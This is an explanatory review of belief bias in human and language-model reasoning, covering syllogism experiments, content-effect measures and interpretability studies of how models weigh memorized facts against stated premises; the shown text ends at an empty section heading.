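# Memorized knowledge against stated premises: how belief bias arises inside language models

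## Belief bias, and the two places an answer can come from

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by whether it follows from the premises. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1920s, mostly with short logical puzzles. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues found in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) that large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, show it too.

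A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions draw on both the prompt and its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and now holds in its weights (the adjustable numbers of the network). The prompt may contain in-context premises, which are statements the user wants the model to work from, whether or not they are true. When the prompt and parametric knowledge support different answers, researchers call this a knowledge conflict. One proposed cause of belief bias in models is that a logic puzzle can create such a conflict, and the model then answers from its parametric knowledge rather than from the premises.

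### Validity, soundness and believability

The usual test material is the syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion. Each of the three sentences relates two categories using "all", "some", "no" or "some ... not". One of the three categories, the middle term, appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. In the textbook case, "All humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human" lead to "Socrates is mortal", and "human" is the middle term. Varying the quantifiers and the order of the terms produces 64 possible pairs of premises. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) count 27 pairs that yield at least one valid conclusion and 37 from which nothing follows. They assume that every category has at least one member and allow the conclusion to mention its two terms in either order.

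An argument is valid if its conclusion would have to be true whenever its premises were true. Validity depends only on the argument's form, so replacing each term with another doesn't change it. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A conclusion is believable if it is true in the actual world, regardless of the premises. (Some papers, including that of Bertolazzi and colleagues, call such conclusions "plausible".) An argument can be valid or invalid, and its conclusion believable or unbelievable. Nearly every experiment on belief bias compares the four resulting combinations, which Bertolazzi and colleagues illustrate with examples about dogs.

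| | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | All labradors are canines; all labradors are dogs | Some dogs are canines |
| Valid, unbelievable | All canines are cats; all canines are dogs | Some dogs are cats |
| Invalid, believable | No dogs are cats; no canines are cats | Some dogs are canines |
| Invalid, unbelievable | All dogs are labradors; some labradors are not canines | No dogs are canines |

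The top two rows have the same form, but only the labrador argument is sound. By its premises, any labrador is both a canine and a dog, so at least one dog is a canine. In the second row, the same step makes any canine both a cat and a dog. This step relies on the convention that categories are non-empty, since if there were no labradors, there would be no example to use.

The third row is troublesome because all three of its sentences are true, but the argument is still invalid. Knowing that neither dogs nor canines are cats doesn't establish how dogs and canines relate to each other. If we replace "canines" with "parrots", the premises are still true, but the conclusion is false because no dog is a parrot. In the last row, the labradors that are not canines need not be dogs, so again nothing follows about dogs.

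Belief and logic lead to the same verdict in the first and last rows and to opposite verdicts in the middle two. A judge who considered only whether the conclusion was believable would get the first and last rows right and the middle two wrong. Comparing accuracy between rows is therefore a much better measure of belief bias than overall accuracy.

### The effect in people

The standard human result comes from *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). Earlier experiments had found belief bias but had not ruled out misread premises as the cause. People often take "All A are B" to imply that all B are A, and they may then reason correctly from that misreading. Evans and colleagues therefore used only premises that keep their meaning when the terms are swapped. "No A are B" means the same as "No B are A", and "Some C are B" means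 the same as "Some B are C". Together, these premises imply that some C are not A, since the Cs that are B cannot be A. They do not imply that some A are not C, because every A might be a C.

They then chose contents for which one order of the conclusion is true and the other false. Suppose that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although this is obviously true. These premises therefore provide both cells in which logic and belief conflict. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises provides the two cells in which they agree.

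The participants were students at Plymouth Polytechnic, and most read the premises in prose passages of about 80 words, written like current-affairs articles. They were instructed to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers in the three experiments.

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
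|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 people) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 (64 people) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 (32 people) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, 92% of people accepted believable conclusions whether or not the argument was valid. For unbelievable conclusions, acceptance rose from 8% when the argument was invalid to 46% when it was valid. So logic had some influence, and belief swayed people much more on invalid arguments (a gap of 84 points) than on valid ones (46 points). The same asymmetry appeared in the later experiments, though in the third it fell just short of statistical significance.

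Those later experiments mainly ruled out other explanations. In the second, one group read the bare premises without any prose, and another did not have to explain its answers. Neither group differed significantly from the rest. In the third, the instructions were stronger and spelled out "if, and only if", but participants still answered "yes" two thirds of the time to invalid problems with believable conclusions.

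A harder confound to remove is that a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so people might reject it because of its premises rather than its conclusion. Evans and colleagues answered this using recordings of people thinking aloud. On valid problems with unbelievable conclusions, 70% of the people who worked from the premises to the conclusion correctly accepted it, so strange premises alone did not stop most of them. People who mentioned only the conclusion answered according to belief 70% of the time.

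Evans and colleagues interpreted all this as a competition between logical and non-logical processes within one person, and dual-process theory later became the most influential version of that idea. On this theory, fast, automatic thinking makes a believable conclusion feel acceptable, while slow, deliberate thinking works out whether it follows from the premises. Errors occur when the slow thinking doesn't run, or runs but doesn't determine the answer. As the theory predicts, people who must answer within ten seconds show more belief bias and make fewer logically correct decisions. Theorists disagree about the order of events. In one version, the fast answer comes first and slow thinking sometimes overrides it. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* uses the time people spend inspecting the parts of a problem to argue that the two run in parallel and the reasoner must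 then resolve the conflict between them. On other explanations, the human answers are less mistaken than they look.

### How a transformer produces the next word

The theory of human reasoning doesn't automatically apply to language models. A model answering in a single word has no slow system; it runs the same fixed sequence of operations for every question. If two processes compete inside the model, they must compete within that sequence.

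Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network built from a stack of similar layers. The model first cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each into a list of numbers, a vector. From there each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. The important property of this stream is that layers add to it and do not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

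$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as the layer receives it, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention output has gone in. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.)

The attention term comes from a set of attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information between positions by comparing the current position with the earlier ones, giving each a weight, and copying over a mixture of their information. To understand a head, we therefore need to know which positions it draws from and what it copies. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. Without needing any stored knowledge about Aunt Sally, a type of head called an induction head matches the second "Aunt"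 with the first, finds the word that came after the first, and copies "Sally" forward as the likely next word.

The other term comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on one position at a time and so can only transform the information already at that position. It expands the vector into many more dimensions, applies a simple nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to the original size. Researchers have traced much of a model's factual knowledge to these blocks.

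After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a score, the logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The relative probabilities of tokens depend only on the differences between their logits. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable.

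Because the final vector is a sum, the difference between two logits is also, to a good approximation, a sum of contributions from individual heads and MLP blocks. We can therefore say how much a particular head raised one word's score relative to another's. Most of the evidence about competing mechanisms depends on this decomposition.

### Warsaw or London

A model can continue the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is" in two ways, and how it produces each is fairly well understood.

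The first route is recall. Early MLP blocks add information associated with Poland, including its capital, to the vector at "Poland". Later attention heads move the relevant item to the last position, where it raises the logit of "Warsaw". The second route is copying. The end of the prompt repeats an earlier stretch of text, so induction heads match the two, attend to the token that came next the first time, and raise the logit of "London". Both routes write into the same vector at the last position. If the model picks its top-scoring token, it outputs the city with the higher total logit.

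Recall depends on attention heads as well as MLP blocks, because the heads bring the fact from "Poland" to the end of the sentence. Attention heads are therefore involved in using both memory and context.

The example comes from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, where models see a false statement followed by a question about the country's capital. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used the repeated-sentence form, with prompts saying that the iPhone "was developed by Google", and put the word "Redefine" in front. That word affects which answer counts as correct, because the task is ambiguous without it, as Yu and colleagues point out. The user may be supplying newer information that they want the model to follow, or the prompt may contain somebody else's falsehood that they want it to ignore. Answering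 "Warsaw" is therefore not a reasoning error in the way that accepting an invalid syllogism is.

### Four ways of looking inside

Researchers mainly use four techniques to find out which route produced an answer, and these differ a good deal in what they can establish.

The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there. Applied to the Poland prompt, it would show the layer at which "London" overtakes "Warsaw". It can mislead in early layers, where the stream may not yet be in the format the scoring step requires. Its evidence is also only correlational, because later layers may not use a word that can be decoded from an earlier one.

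Activation patching tests whether an internal activation affects a model's answer. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts and replaces an activation in the second run, such as the output of one attention head, with the corresponding activation from the first. If the answer shifts toward that of the first prompt, the activation carried information that the model uses. The result applies to the layer, component and position chosen, and does not show how the model computed that information.

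Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing its output with zero or an average value. If a behavior collapses, the component was necessary for it. An unchanged behavior doesn't show that the component was uninvolved, because large models have a lot of redundancy and another component may have done the same job. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing the damage with that from ablating the same number of random components, because breaking any part of a network tends to make it somewhat worse.

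A steering vector is a direction that experimenters add to the residual stream while the model runs, without retraining it. They often compute it by averaging the activations over examples of one behavior and subtracting the average over examples of the opposite behavior. If adding the vector changes the model's answers in the expected way, the direction has a causal influence on them. But adding it may also change several things at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use, so successful steering is weak evidence about how the model ordinarily produces its answers. A vector that works on one set of problems may also fail on another.

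### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that belief bias is a knowledge conflict, like the one between "Warsaw" and "London", in which parametric knowledge outweighs the premises. When a model judges whether "Some dogs are canines" follows from "No dogs are cats" and "No canines are cats", its knowledge that dogs are canines would raise the score of "valid", while whatever it extracts from the premises would raise the score of "invalid". The model would accept the argument when the first contribution is larger.

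The parallel with the Poland example is looser than it looks. First, a head can copy "London" from the prompt, but the model has to work out the verdict "invalid" because the premises don't contain it. The model may fail to do this, and then no other answer competes with memory. Second, the premises don't contradict what the model knows. Evans and colleagues noticed the same thing about the problems they gave to people, where the premises leave an invalid conclusion open and people may feel entitled to fall back on belief when nothing contradicts it. Third, the remembered fact is not itself one of the possible answers. The model has to turn "dogs are canines" into "valid", a step the Poland example doesn't require.

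The four techniques can test this hypothesis. If the mechanism is shared, the components that favor "Warsaw" over "London" should also favor "valid" when a conclusion is believable. Ablating them should make the model reject more invalid but believable arguments while still recognizing valid ones. If the components are different, or if ablating them doesn't reduce the bias, the research on conflicting facts describes a related but separate problem, and its findings can't be assumed to apply to logic.

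## How far believable conclusions sway language models' logical judgements

The founding study of belief bias in language models is by Lampinen and colleagues, published online in 2022 and in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. They wrote new problems, to reduce the risk that the problems had appeared in the models' training data, and gave them to people and to five models: Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 (a version of PaLM 2 with extra training in following instructions), and GPT-3.5. All five are far weaker than today's models.

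### The same problems for people and models

The easiest of the three tasks was natural language inference, which here meant choosing how to complete a sentence. After "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", the options were "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". Only the second follows, although it is false. People and models both did well, and content had no statistically detectable effect on their accuracy.

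Syllogisms were harder, and here the bias was clear. People and all five models were more accurate when believability agreed with validity (p ≤ 0.01 in every case). The main error was accepting a believable conclusion whether or not it followed, as Evans and colleagues had found in people. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the answers of people, GPT-3.5 and the two larger PaLM models depended more on the logic. The answers of Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 depended mostly on content, whether or not the conclusion was believable.

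The third task was the Wason selection task, which has no conclusion to believe or disbelieve. A person sees four cards and a rule, for example that any card with a D on its front must have a 3 on its back. The cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the person must pick the ones that could prove the rule false. The right cards are D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but people pick 3 much more often than 7. They do far better when the rule is familiar, for example that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Lampinen and colleagues required exactly two cards, so random choice succeeds one time in six. Their human participants did not beat chance overall, and the slowest 15% beat it only on realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than the people and also did better on realistic rules, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five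 models.

Content mattered least where the logic was easiest, as we would expect if belief has more influence when a model handles the logic less well. The models also tended to be less confident on the syllogisms that took people longer, even after Lampinen and colleagues controlled for problem type and whether the answer was right.

The bias persisted with different instructions, with worked examples in the prompt and with a different scoring method, though the scoring method did affect other results. Lampinen and colleagues had corrected each answer's probability for how likely the model was to give that answer anyway. Without this correction, several models called every syllogism valid. A general preference for one answer is easy to mistake for belief bias, so a good measure has to distinguish them.

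### The content effect score

Bertolazzi and colleagues, whose dog syllogisms appeared earlier, proposed such a measure. Let $A$ be a model's accuracy on one of the four combinations of validity and believability. The content effect score is

$$\mathrm{CE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{\text{valid, believable}} - A_{\text{valid, unbelievable}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, unbelievable}} - A_{\text{invalid, believable}})\big].$$

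Each bracketed difference is the accuracy gained when belief and logic agree. A score of 1 means belief decides every answer, and 0 means no bias. A model that always answers "valid" gets 0, because it is right on all the valid arguments and wrong on all the invalid ones, regardless of content. A model that guesses at random also gets 0, so the score needs to be read alongside accuracy.

Bertolazzi and colleagues built 1,280 syllogisms from all 64 premise pairs and ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. They tested models on 30% of the syllogisms. In one condition, the model had to reply only "valid" or "invalid". In the other, it first wrote out its reasoning (a chain of thought). The table gives percentage accuracy for two models from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models.

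| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, answer only | 100.00 | 60.92 | 67.50 | 98.04 | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | 98.67 | 93.10 | 86.64 | 100.00 | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-14B, answer only | 97.33 | 60.92 | 90.83 | 97.06 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-14B, chain of thought | 95.31 | 92.50 | 99.10 | 99.90 | 0.014 |

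For the first row, the difference on valid arguments is 100.00 − 60.92 = 39.08 points, and on invalid arguments 98.04 − 67.50 = 30.54 points. Their average is 34.81 points, or 0.348. (The last row's accuracies actually give 0.018, and the paper's fuller table has 0.017. Any of these is close to zero.)

People in the three experiments by Evans and colleagues score about 0.65, 0.39 and 0.50 under the same formula. The comparison is only rough because Evans and colleagues picked premises likely to provoke the bias.

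Believable conclusions raise Qwen3-14B's acceptance rate by 36 points on valid arguments but only 6 on invalid ones. Of the ten models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested without written reasoning, nine had a larger gap on valid arguments and one had equal gaps. The gap on valid arguments was largest in Qwen2.5-7B, which accepted all of those with a believable conclusion but only 29% of those with an unbelievable one. Evans and colleagues found the opposite in people, whose bias was larger on invalid arguments. Some of the difference may come from the materials. The invalid arguments given to the models cover all 37 premise pairs from which nothing follows, and many of these may be easier to reject than the ones Evans and colleagues chose.

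This matters for the idea that belief bias is a knowledge conflict. In a valid argument with a false conclusion, at least one premise, such as "All canines are cats", contradicts what the model knows. Most of the measured bias therefore falls on the syllogisms most like the prompt that places Poland's capital in London. But models, like people, might reject these arguments because of their premises rather than their conclusions.

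### What changes when the model writes out its reasoning

A model that writes out a chain of thought can work out an intermediate result and then use it, because it reads the steps it has already written when producing the next. Across the ten models, scores ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 without written reasoning and from −0.006 to 0.147 with it. Nine of the ten improved. Qwen3-32B, which had the lowest score without written reasoning, barely changed (0.063 to 0.064), and with a chain of thought it still rejected about one in eight valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

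The benefit seems to depend on the model writing out the steps. Under two of the three wordings that asked it to reason, Qwen2.5-7B answered most problems directly. Its average score was 0.226 over all three wordings, against 0.147 for the one that worked. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) added "Think through step by step" to a prompt that still required a one-word answer, and found no significant difference in accuracy over 14 models.

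Older models showed belief bias even when they wrote out their reasoning. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024) gave Pythia and LLaMA models two premises and nine options: eight possible conclusions and "Nothing follows". The models wrote a chain of thought before choosing, but most were still less accurate on valid problems when the correct conclusion was false in the real world. They also rarely chose "Nothing follows". The best model, a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, got 32.5% of the problems with that answer right, while people in six earlier studies averaged about 41%.

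Some of these errors were unrelated to belief. The smaller LLaMA-3's answers fitted a rule of thumb from psychology, in which a reasoner guesses the conclusion's quantifier ("all", "some", "no") from those in the premises. Five worked examples with nonsense words in place of real categories did not remove the content effect, but fine-tuning on such examples did. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the 2025 dataset builds on this one.

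### Arguments with "if", "or" and "not"

Syllogisms are a narrow test. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (first released as *If Pigs Could Fly*), Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) extended the testing to propositional logic, where the parts of an argument are whole statements joined by words like "if" and "or". Their benchmark, CounterLogic, has 1,800 problems in nine argument forms. They ran 11 models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, on CounterLogic and five other datasets, with a chain of thought throughout. They told the models to use only the premises and ignore factual correctness. Average accuracy was 72% when the conclusion agreed with what the models knew and 58% when it conflicted.

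The gap averages 14 points but varies widely by dataset and argument form. The datasets include logic problems and questions about conflicting facts, and the widest gap for any dataset was 27 points, on a set of syllogisms. Within CounterLogic, the gap was minimal for modus ponens ("if A then B; A; so B"). It was about 32 points for disjunctive syllogism ("A or B; not A; so B") and above 30 for destructive dilemma, another form that relies on negation. These comparisons use only valid arguments, so they correspond to the first half of the content effect formula.

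When Joishy and colleagues lengthened the "if" arguments with intermediate steps, the gap between familiar and conflicting content stayed roughly the same. This counts against the simple explanation that models fall back on belief because they have lost track of the deduction. Models were generally less accurate on problems with negation (about 74%, against 84% without it), so the kind of difficulty may matter more than the number of steps.

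They also halved the gap, from 14 points to 7, by first asking the model whether a statement in the problem was true and only then asking for the logical verdict. Putting both requests in one prompt did not help. They take this as evidence that the models can do the logic but have trouble setting their knowledge aside. The result fits that reading, although asking about truth separately may also make it clearer that the second question is about logic.

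### How much bias remains in reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and the best ones show very little belief bias on short syllogisms. Poddar and colleagues measured accuracy on arguments where belief and logic agree and on arguments where they conflict. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% on the first kind and 98.6% on the second. The gap was 0.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.8 for the open model GPT-OSS-20B, and 7.9 for DeepSeek V3.1. The two Gemini models never accepted an invalid argument. Their only errors were rejecting valid arguments whose conclusions were unbelievable or made of nonsense words. The strongest models of late 2026 probably do at least as well as these 2025 models.

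The large gaps in the same experiment are misleading because Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which left the two groups of arguments badly unbalanced. Of the 82 arguments in which belief and logic supposedly agree, 64 are invalid, compared with only 20 of the 78 in which they conflict. A model that rejected every argument would therefore show a gap of about 52 points, even if belief had no effect on its answers. Qwen3-Next Thinking, also a reasoning model, had a gap of 28 points. It was too cautious, accepting only 43% of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones. If it had rejected valid arguments at the same rate whatever their content, the gap would have been about 30 points, so the observed gap gives no evidence of belief bias.

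In early 2026, SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, ran a task on separating content from logical form. Teams had to judge syllogisms in English and 11 other languages, some with irrelevant premises added. The wording was more varied than in earlier tests. One example starts with "Not all canines are aquatic creatures known as fish", adds a premise about fish and mammals, and concludes that every canine is a mammal, which is true but doesn't follow from the premises.

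Many entries used something other than a language model to do the logic. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help extract the form of each argument and then looked that form up in a table of valid ones, which earned a perfect score on the English task. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, combined five language-model classifiers with a formal solver. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used only a language model, fine-tuned on arguments with placeholders instead of real categories, and reached 96.34% accuracy. These results show that the task can be solved when content is removed, but they are weaker evidence of how biased an ordinary model is.

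The competition's content effect score also differs from the one above: it runs from 0 to 100 and averages absolute differences, including the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. The two scores match for a strongly biased model (Qwen2.5-32B without written reasoning would get 34.8). But a model that always answered "valid" would get 50 in the competition and 0 under the earlier formula.

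Absolute differences have another drawback, which Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out. Even if a model is equally accurate on all four groups, the measured accuracies will differ a little by chance, and taking absolute values stops these differences from cancelling. For a model with true accuracy $a$ and $N$ arguments per group, the expected score is about

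$$200\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{\pi N}}.$$

The English test set had roughly 48 arguments per group, so an unbiased model with 98% accuracy should score about 2.3. Kartáč and colleagues' own entry scored 3.21 with 95.29% accuracy, and the formula gives about 3.5 for an unbiased model at that accuracy. Only four entries in the English task scored significantly differently from an unbiased model.

Small models still show a clear effect when they work alone. When Kartáč and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B Thinking directly for a verdict on 500 of the training problems, it reached 84.17% accuracy with a content effect of 14.67, compared with about 4 expected by chance. When they gave it the arguments already translated into logical formulas, its accuracy fell to 79.22% and its content effect rose to 20.21. The formulas still used words such as "bird" as symbols, so the translation had not removed the content.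 Bertolazzi and colleagues had measured a score of only 0.003 for a Qwen3 model of the same size with a chain of thought, on arguments with much more uniform wording. The scores are not equivalent, but a near-zero result on one set of simple sentences does not guarantee the same on another.

When systems are highly accurate, their remaining errors may be due more to the test than to the model. Kartáč and colleagues combined Qwen3-4B with a theorem prover, and the system made 21 errors on the same 500 problems. Only two were clear mistakes by the system. Ten came from wrong labels in the dataset and nine from differences between logical conventions, such as whether "It is not true that any flower is a plant" means that no flowers are plants or only that some are not.

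Newer models can still fail to revise an earlier belief when the task requires it. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning in which new information can overturn a conclusion, includes a measure of confirmation bias. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. GPT-5.1 scored 0.94 on problems about general rules with exceptions and 0.25 on problems about properties that categories inherit from broader ones. These are not content effect scores, and updating a belief is a different task from judging a fixed argument. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B, whose content effect score had not improved with a chain of thought.

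## How memorized and stated answers develop from layer to layer

A conflict between two facts is easier to trace through a network than a conflict in logic, because each answer is a single word with its own logit. Ortu and colleagues tracked both words in 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the memorized answer is "Apple" and the stated one is "Google". They mainly studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They repeated the analysis on Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers and nearly sixty times as many parameters.

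### Following one prompt

If $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the attention and MLP outputs that layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream, the final vector at the last position after $L$ layers is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell).$$

To score the tokens, the model rescales this vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$. With the logit lens, the same step at layer $\ell$ gives

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell).$$

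Ortu and colleagues also applied it to the output of each attention block, MLP block and head separately. For any such component, they defined the margin

$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{Google}) - \text{logit}(\text{Apple}).$$

A component with a positive margin pushes the model toward the stated answer.

In GPT-2, the memorized answer first appears at the subject, "iPhone". Averaged over all the prompts, the first MLP block about doubles that answer's logit there, from 0.38 to 0.74 in the first sentence and from 0.90 to 1.93 in the second. The stated answer is strongest at its own position in the first sentence. At the last position, where the model predicts the next word, both logits start below 1 and climb to about 15. The logit for "Google", the stated answer, starts to exceed the memorized answer's after the fifth layer.

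The margins are close to zero in layers 0 to 4 for both attention and MLP blocks, but attention contributes more in later layers. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found attention margins of about 1.3 in layers 7 and 9, while no MLP block went much above 0.7. Two attention heads supply 75% of layer 7's contribution to "Google", and another two supply 65% of layer 9's. By the end of the network, the stated answer outscores the memorized one on 96% of prompts. The memorized answer does better when the two words are similar in meaning, and in Pythia-6.9B it outscores the stated answer almost 45% of the time for very similar pairs.

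### The heads that favor the fact

Ortu and colleagues found that two heads in GPT-2 small, head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11, account for about 70% of the network's total push toward the memorized answer, "Apple". Both attend mainly to the word "Google" rather than "iPhone", and they lower its logit. Their average contributions to that logit are −1.13 and −1.05, the lowest of any heads in the model. They contribute little to the logit of "Apple", less than the average head in those layers does. Earlier research had identified both heads as suppressing copying.

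When the model answers "Apple", it is largely because "Google" has been suppressed. Removing both attention heads cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

Ortu and colleagues also tried making the two heads stronger. In each head, they multiplied the attention weight from the last position to "Google" by five. They left the other weights alone, so the heads took in five times as much from that word and subtracted correspondingly more from its score. Factual answers rose from 4% to 50%, after a change to two of the model's 33,264 attention weights for the prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three weights raised them from 30% to 50%. (They had also tried multiplying by 2, 10 and 100, and five worked best.)

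The intervention mostly lowers the score of the stated answer rather than improving the model's recall, and the model gives the memorized answer if that answer has the next-highest score. It is hard to see how the same mechanism could produce belief bias, because the premises of a syllogism don't contain a verdict for an attention head to suppress. An instruction to answer "valid" or "invalid" contains both words, but lowering the scores of both would favor neither.

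### How much depends on the prompts

Ortu and colleagues meant to keep only prompts about facts the model had memorized, since otherwise nothing competes with the copied word. However, their filter also let other prompts through. When Dotsinski and colleagues removed the "Redefine" sentence, GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B on 9,137. Almost half of the GPT-2 prompts may therefore not have set up a conflict.

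On 6,098 properly filtered prompts, GPT-2 still gave the stated answer 95% of the time, and the same heads still worked by suppressing it. The claim that the memorized answer is especially strong at the subject did not hold up well in Pythia, where the words of the relation ("was developed by") seemed to matter more.

The subject may seem important in GPT-2 because of the choice of prompts. More than half of them concern vehicles or computers and electronics, and nearly all of those ask which company makes a product. The product's name often begins with the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007", so a model can find the answer there without recalling anything. The iPhone prompt doesn't have this problem. On prompts about arts and entertainment, where the subject's name rarely contains the answer, neither answer was strong at the subject. Strengthening the two suppression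 heads also made the fact win most of the time in only three categories: vehicles, computers and electronics, and internet and telecom. Some of the jump from 4% to 50% may therefore come from copying the answer out of the product's name.

The important heads also differed somewhat between subjects. Other methods for finding heads that favor memory or context have a similar problem. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that half of the most influential context heads favored memory instead when the form of the conflict changed.

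Ending the prompt with a question had a larger effect. The original prompts repeat a sentence almost to its end, which is when induction heads copy. Dotsinski and colleagues kept the false statement but replaced the second sentence with "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The next table gives GPT-2's answers as percentages of all the prompts in each format, before and after the researchers multiplied the two attention weights by five.

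| | True answer | Stated answer | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 5.0 | 95.0 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence, weights × 5 | 44.6 | 52.1 | 3.3 |
| Question | 49.8 | 50.2 | 0 |
| Question, weights × 5 | 63.5 | 4.0 | 32.4 |

The zeros are there because Dotsinski and colleagues had discarded prompts that originally produced a third answer. Asking a question raised the true answer about as much as the intervention had. The last row also illustrates suppression best. The stated answer fell by 46 points, almost to zero, but the true answer gained only 14. In most of the remaining cases, the model gave some other answer.

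The opening word mattered far less. With "Review" in place of "Redefine", the true answer won 1.9% of the time, and with "Assess" 6.4%. GPT-2 was probably finishing a sentence it had just seen, and "Redefine" probably had little effect as an instruction. A syllogism's conclusion combines terms from two premises, so a model can rarely complete it by copying an earlier sentence. The 96% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much weight a model gives to premises in general.

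### Larger models, and pictures

Suppression is much harder to locate in a newer model. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found just one head that strongly favored the stated answer, while support for the fact was spread over many. Switching off that head, or strengthening the two heads that most favored the fact, raised factual answers only from 15% to 22%. The logit lens showed practically nothing for either answer in the first 15 of the model's 32 layers, and the last layer contributed about half of the final logits. Dotsinski and colleagues leave open whether the competition in this model involves many more components or the method misses some of the important ones.

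The late timing does seem to be general. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, applied the logit lens to 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Their prompts gave a country a false capital and then asked for the real one. At each layer they computed

$$\Delta_\ell = \log P_\ell(\text{stated}) - \log P_\ell(\text{memorized}),$$

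averaged over 500 prompts per condition. This equals the difference between the two logits, so it measures the running total up to layer $\ell$, where Ortu and colleagues' margins measured single contributions. In every family, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. Which answer then won varied a great deal with the model and the wording.

The pattern extends to models that take images as input. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, put the false information in a picture. In one example, the picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the model has to complete "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With it, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" reached 26%. Attention blocks tended to favor the answer shown in the picture, and MLP blocks the memorized one. Both tendencies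 were strongest near the end of the network.

They then picked the 20 heads that most favored each side. They reduced attention to the image in one group and increased attention to the text in the other. This raised the share of memorized answers from 27% to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT, and from about a fifth to 83% in Gemma3-12B. Making the same changes to 100 random heads had little effect. The heads that favored memory gave 29% of their attention to the picture, compared with 61% for the opposing group, whereas the suppression heads in GPT-2 concentrated on the conflicting evidence. Both studies locate the competition between memorized and conflicting answers in the same place, but the memorized answer may not prevail in the same way.

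### Correct answers that disappear in late layers

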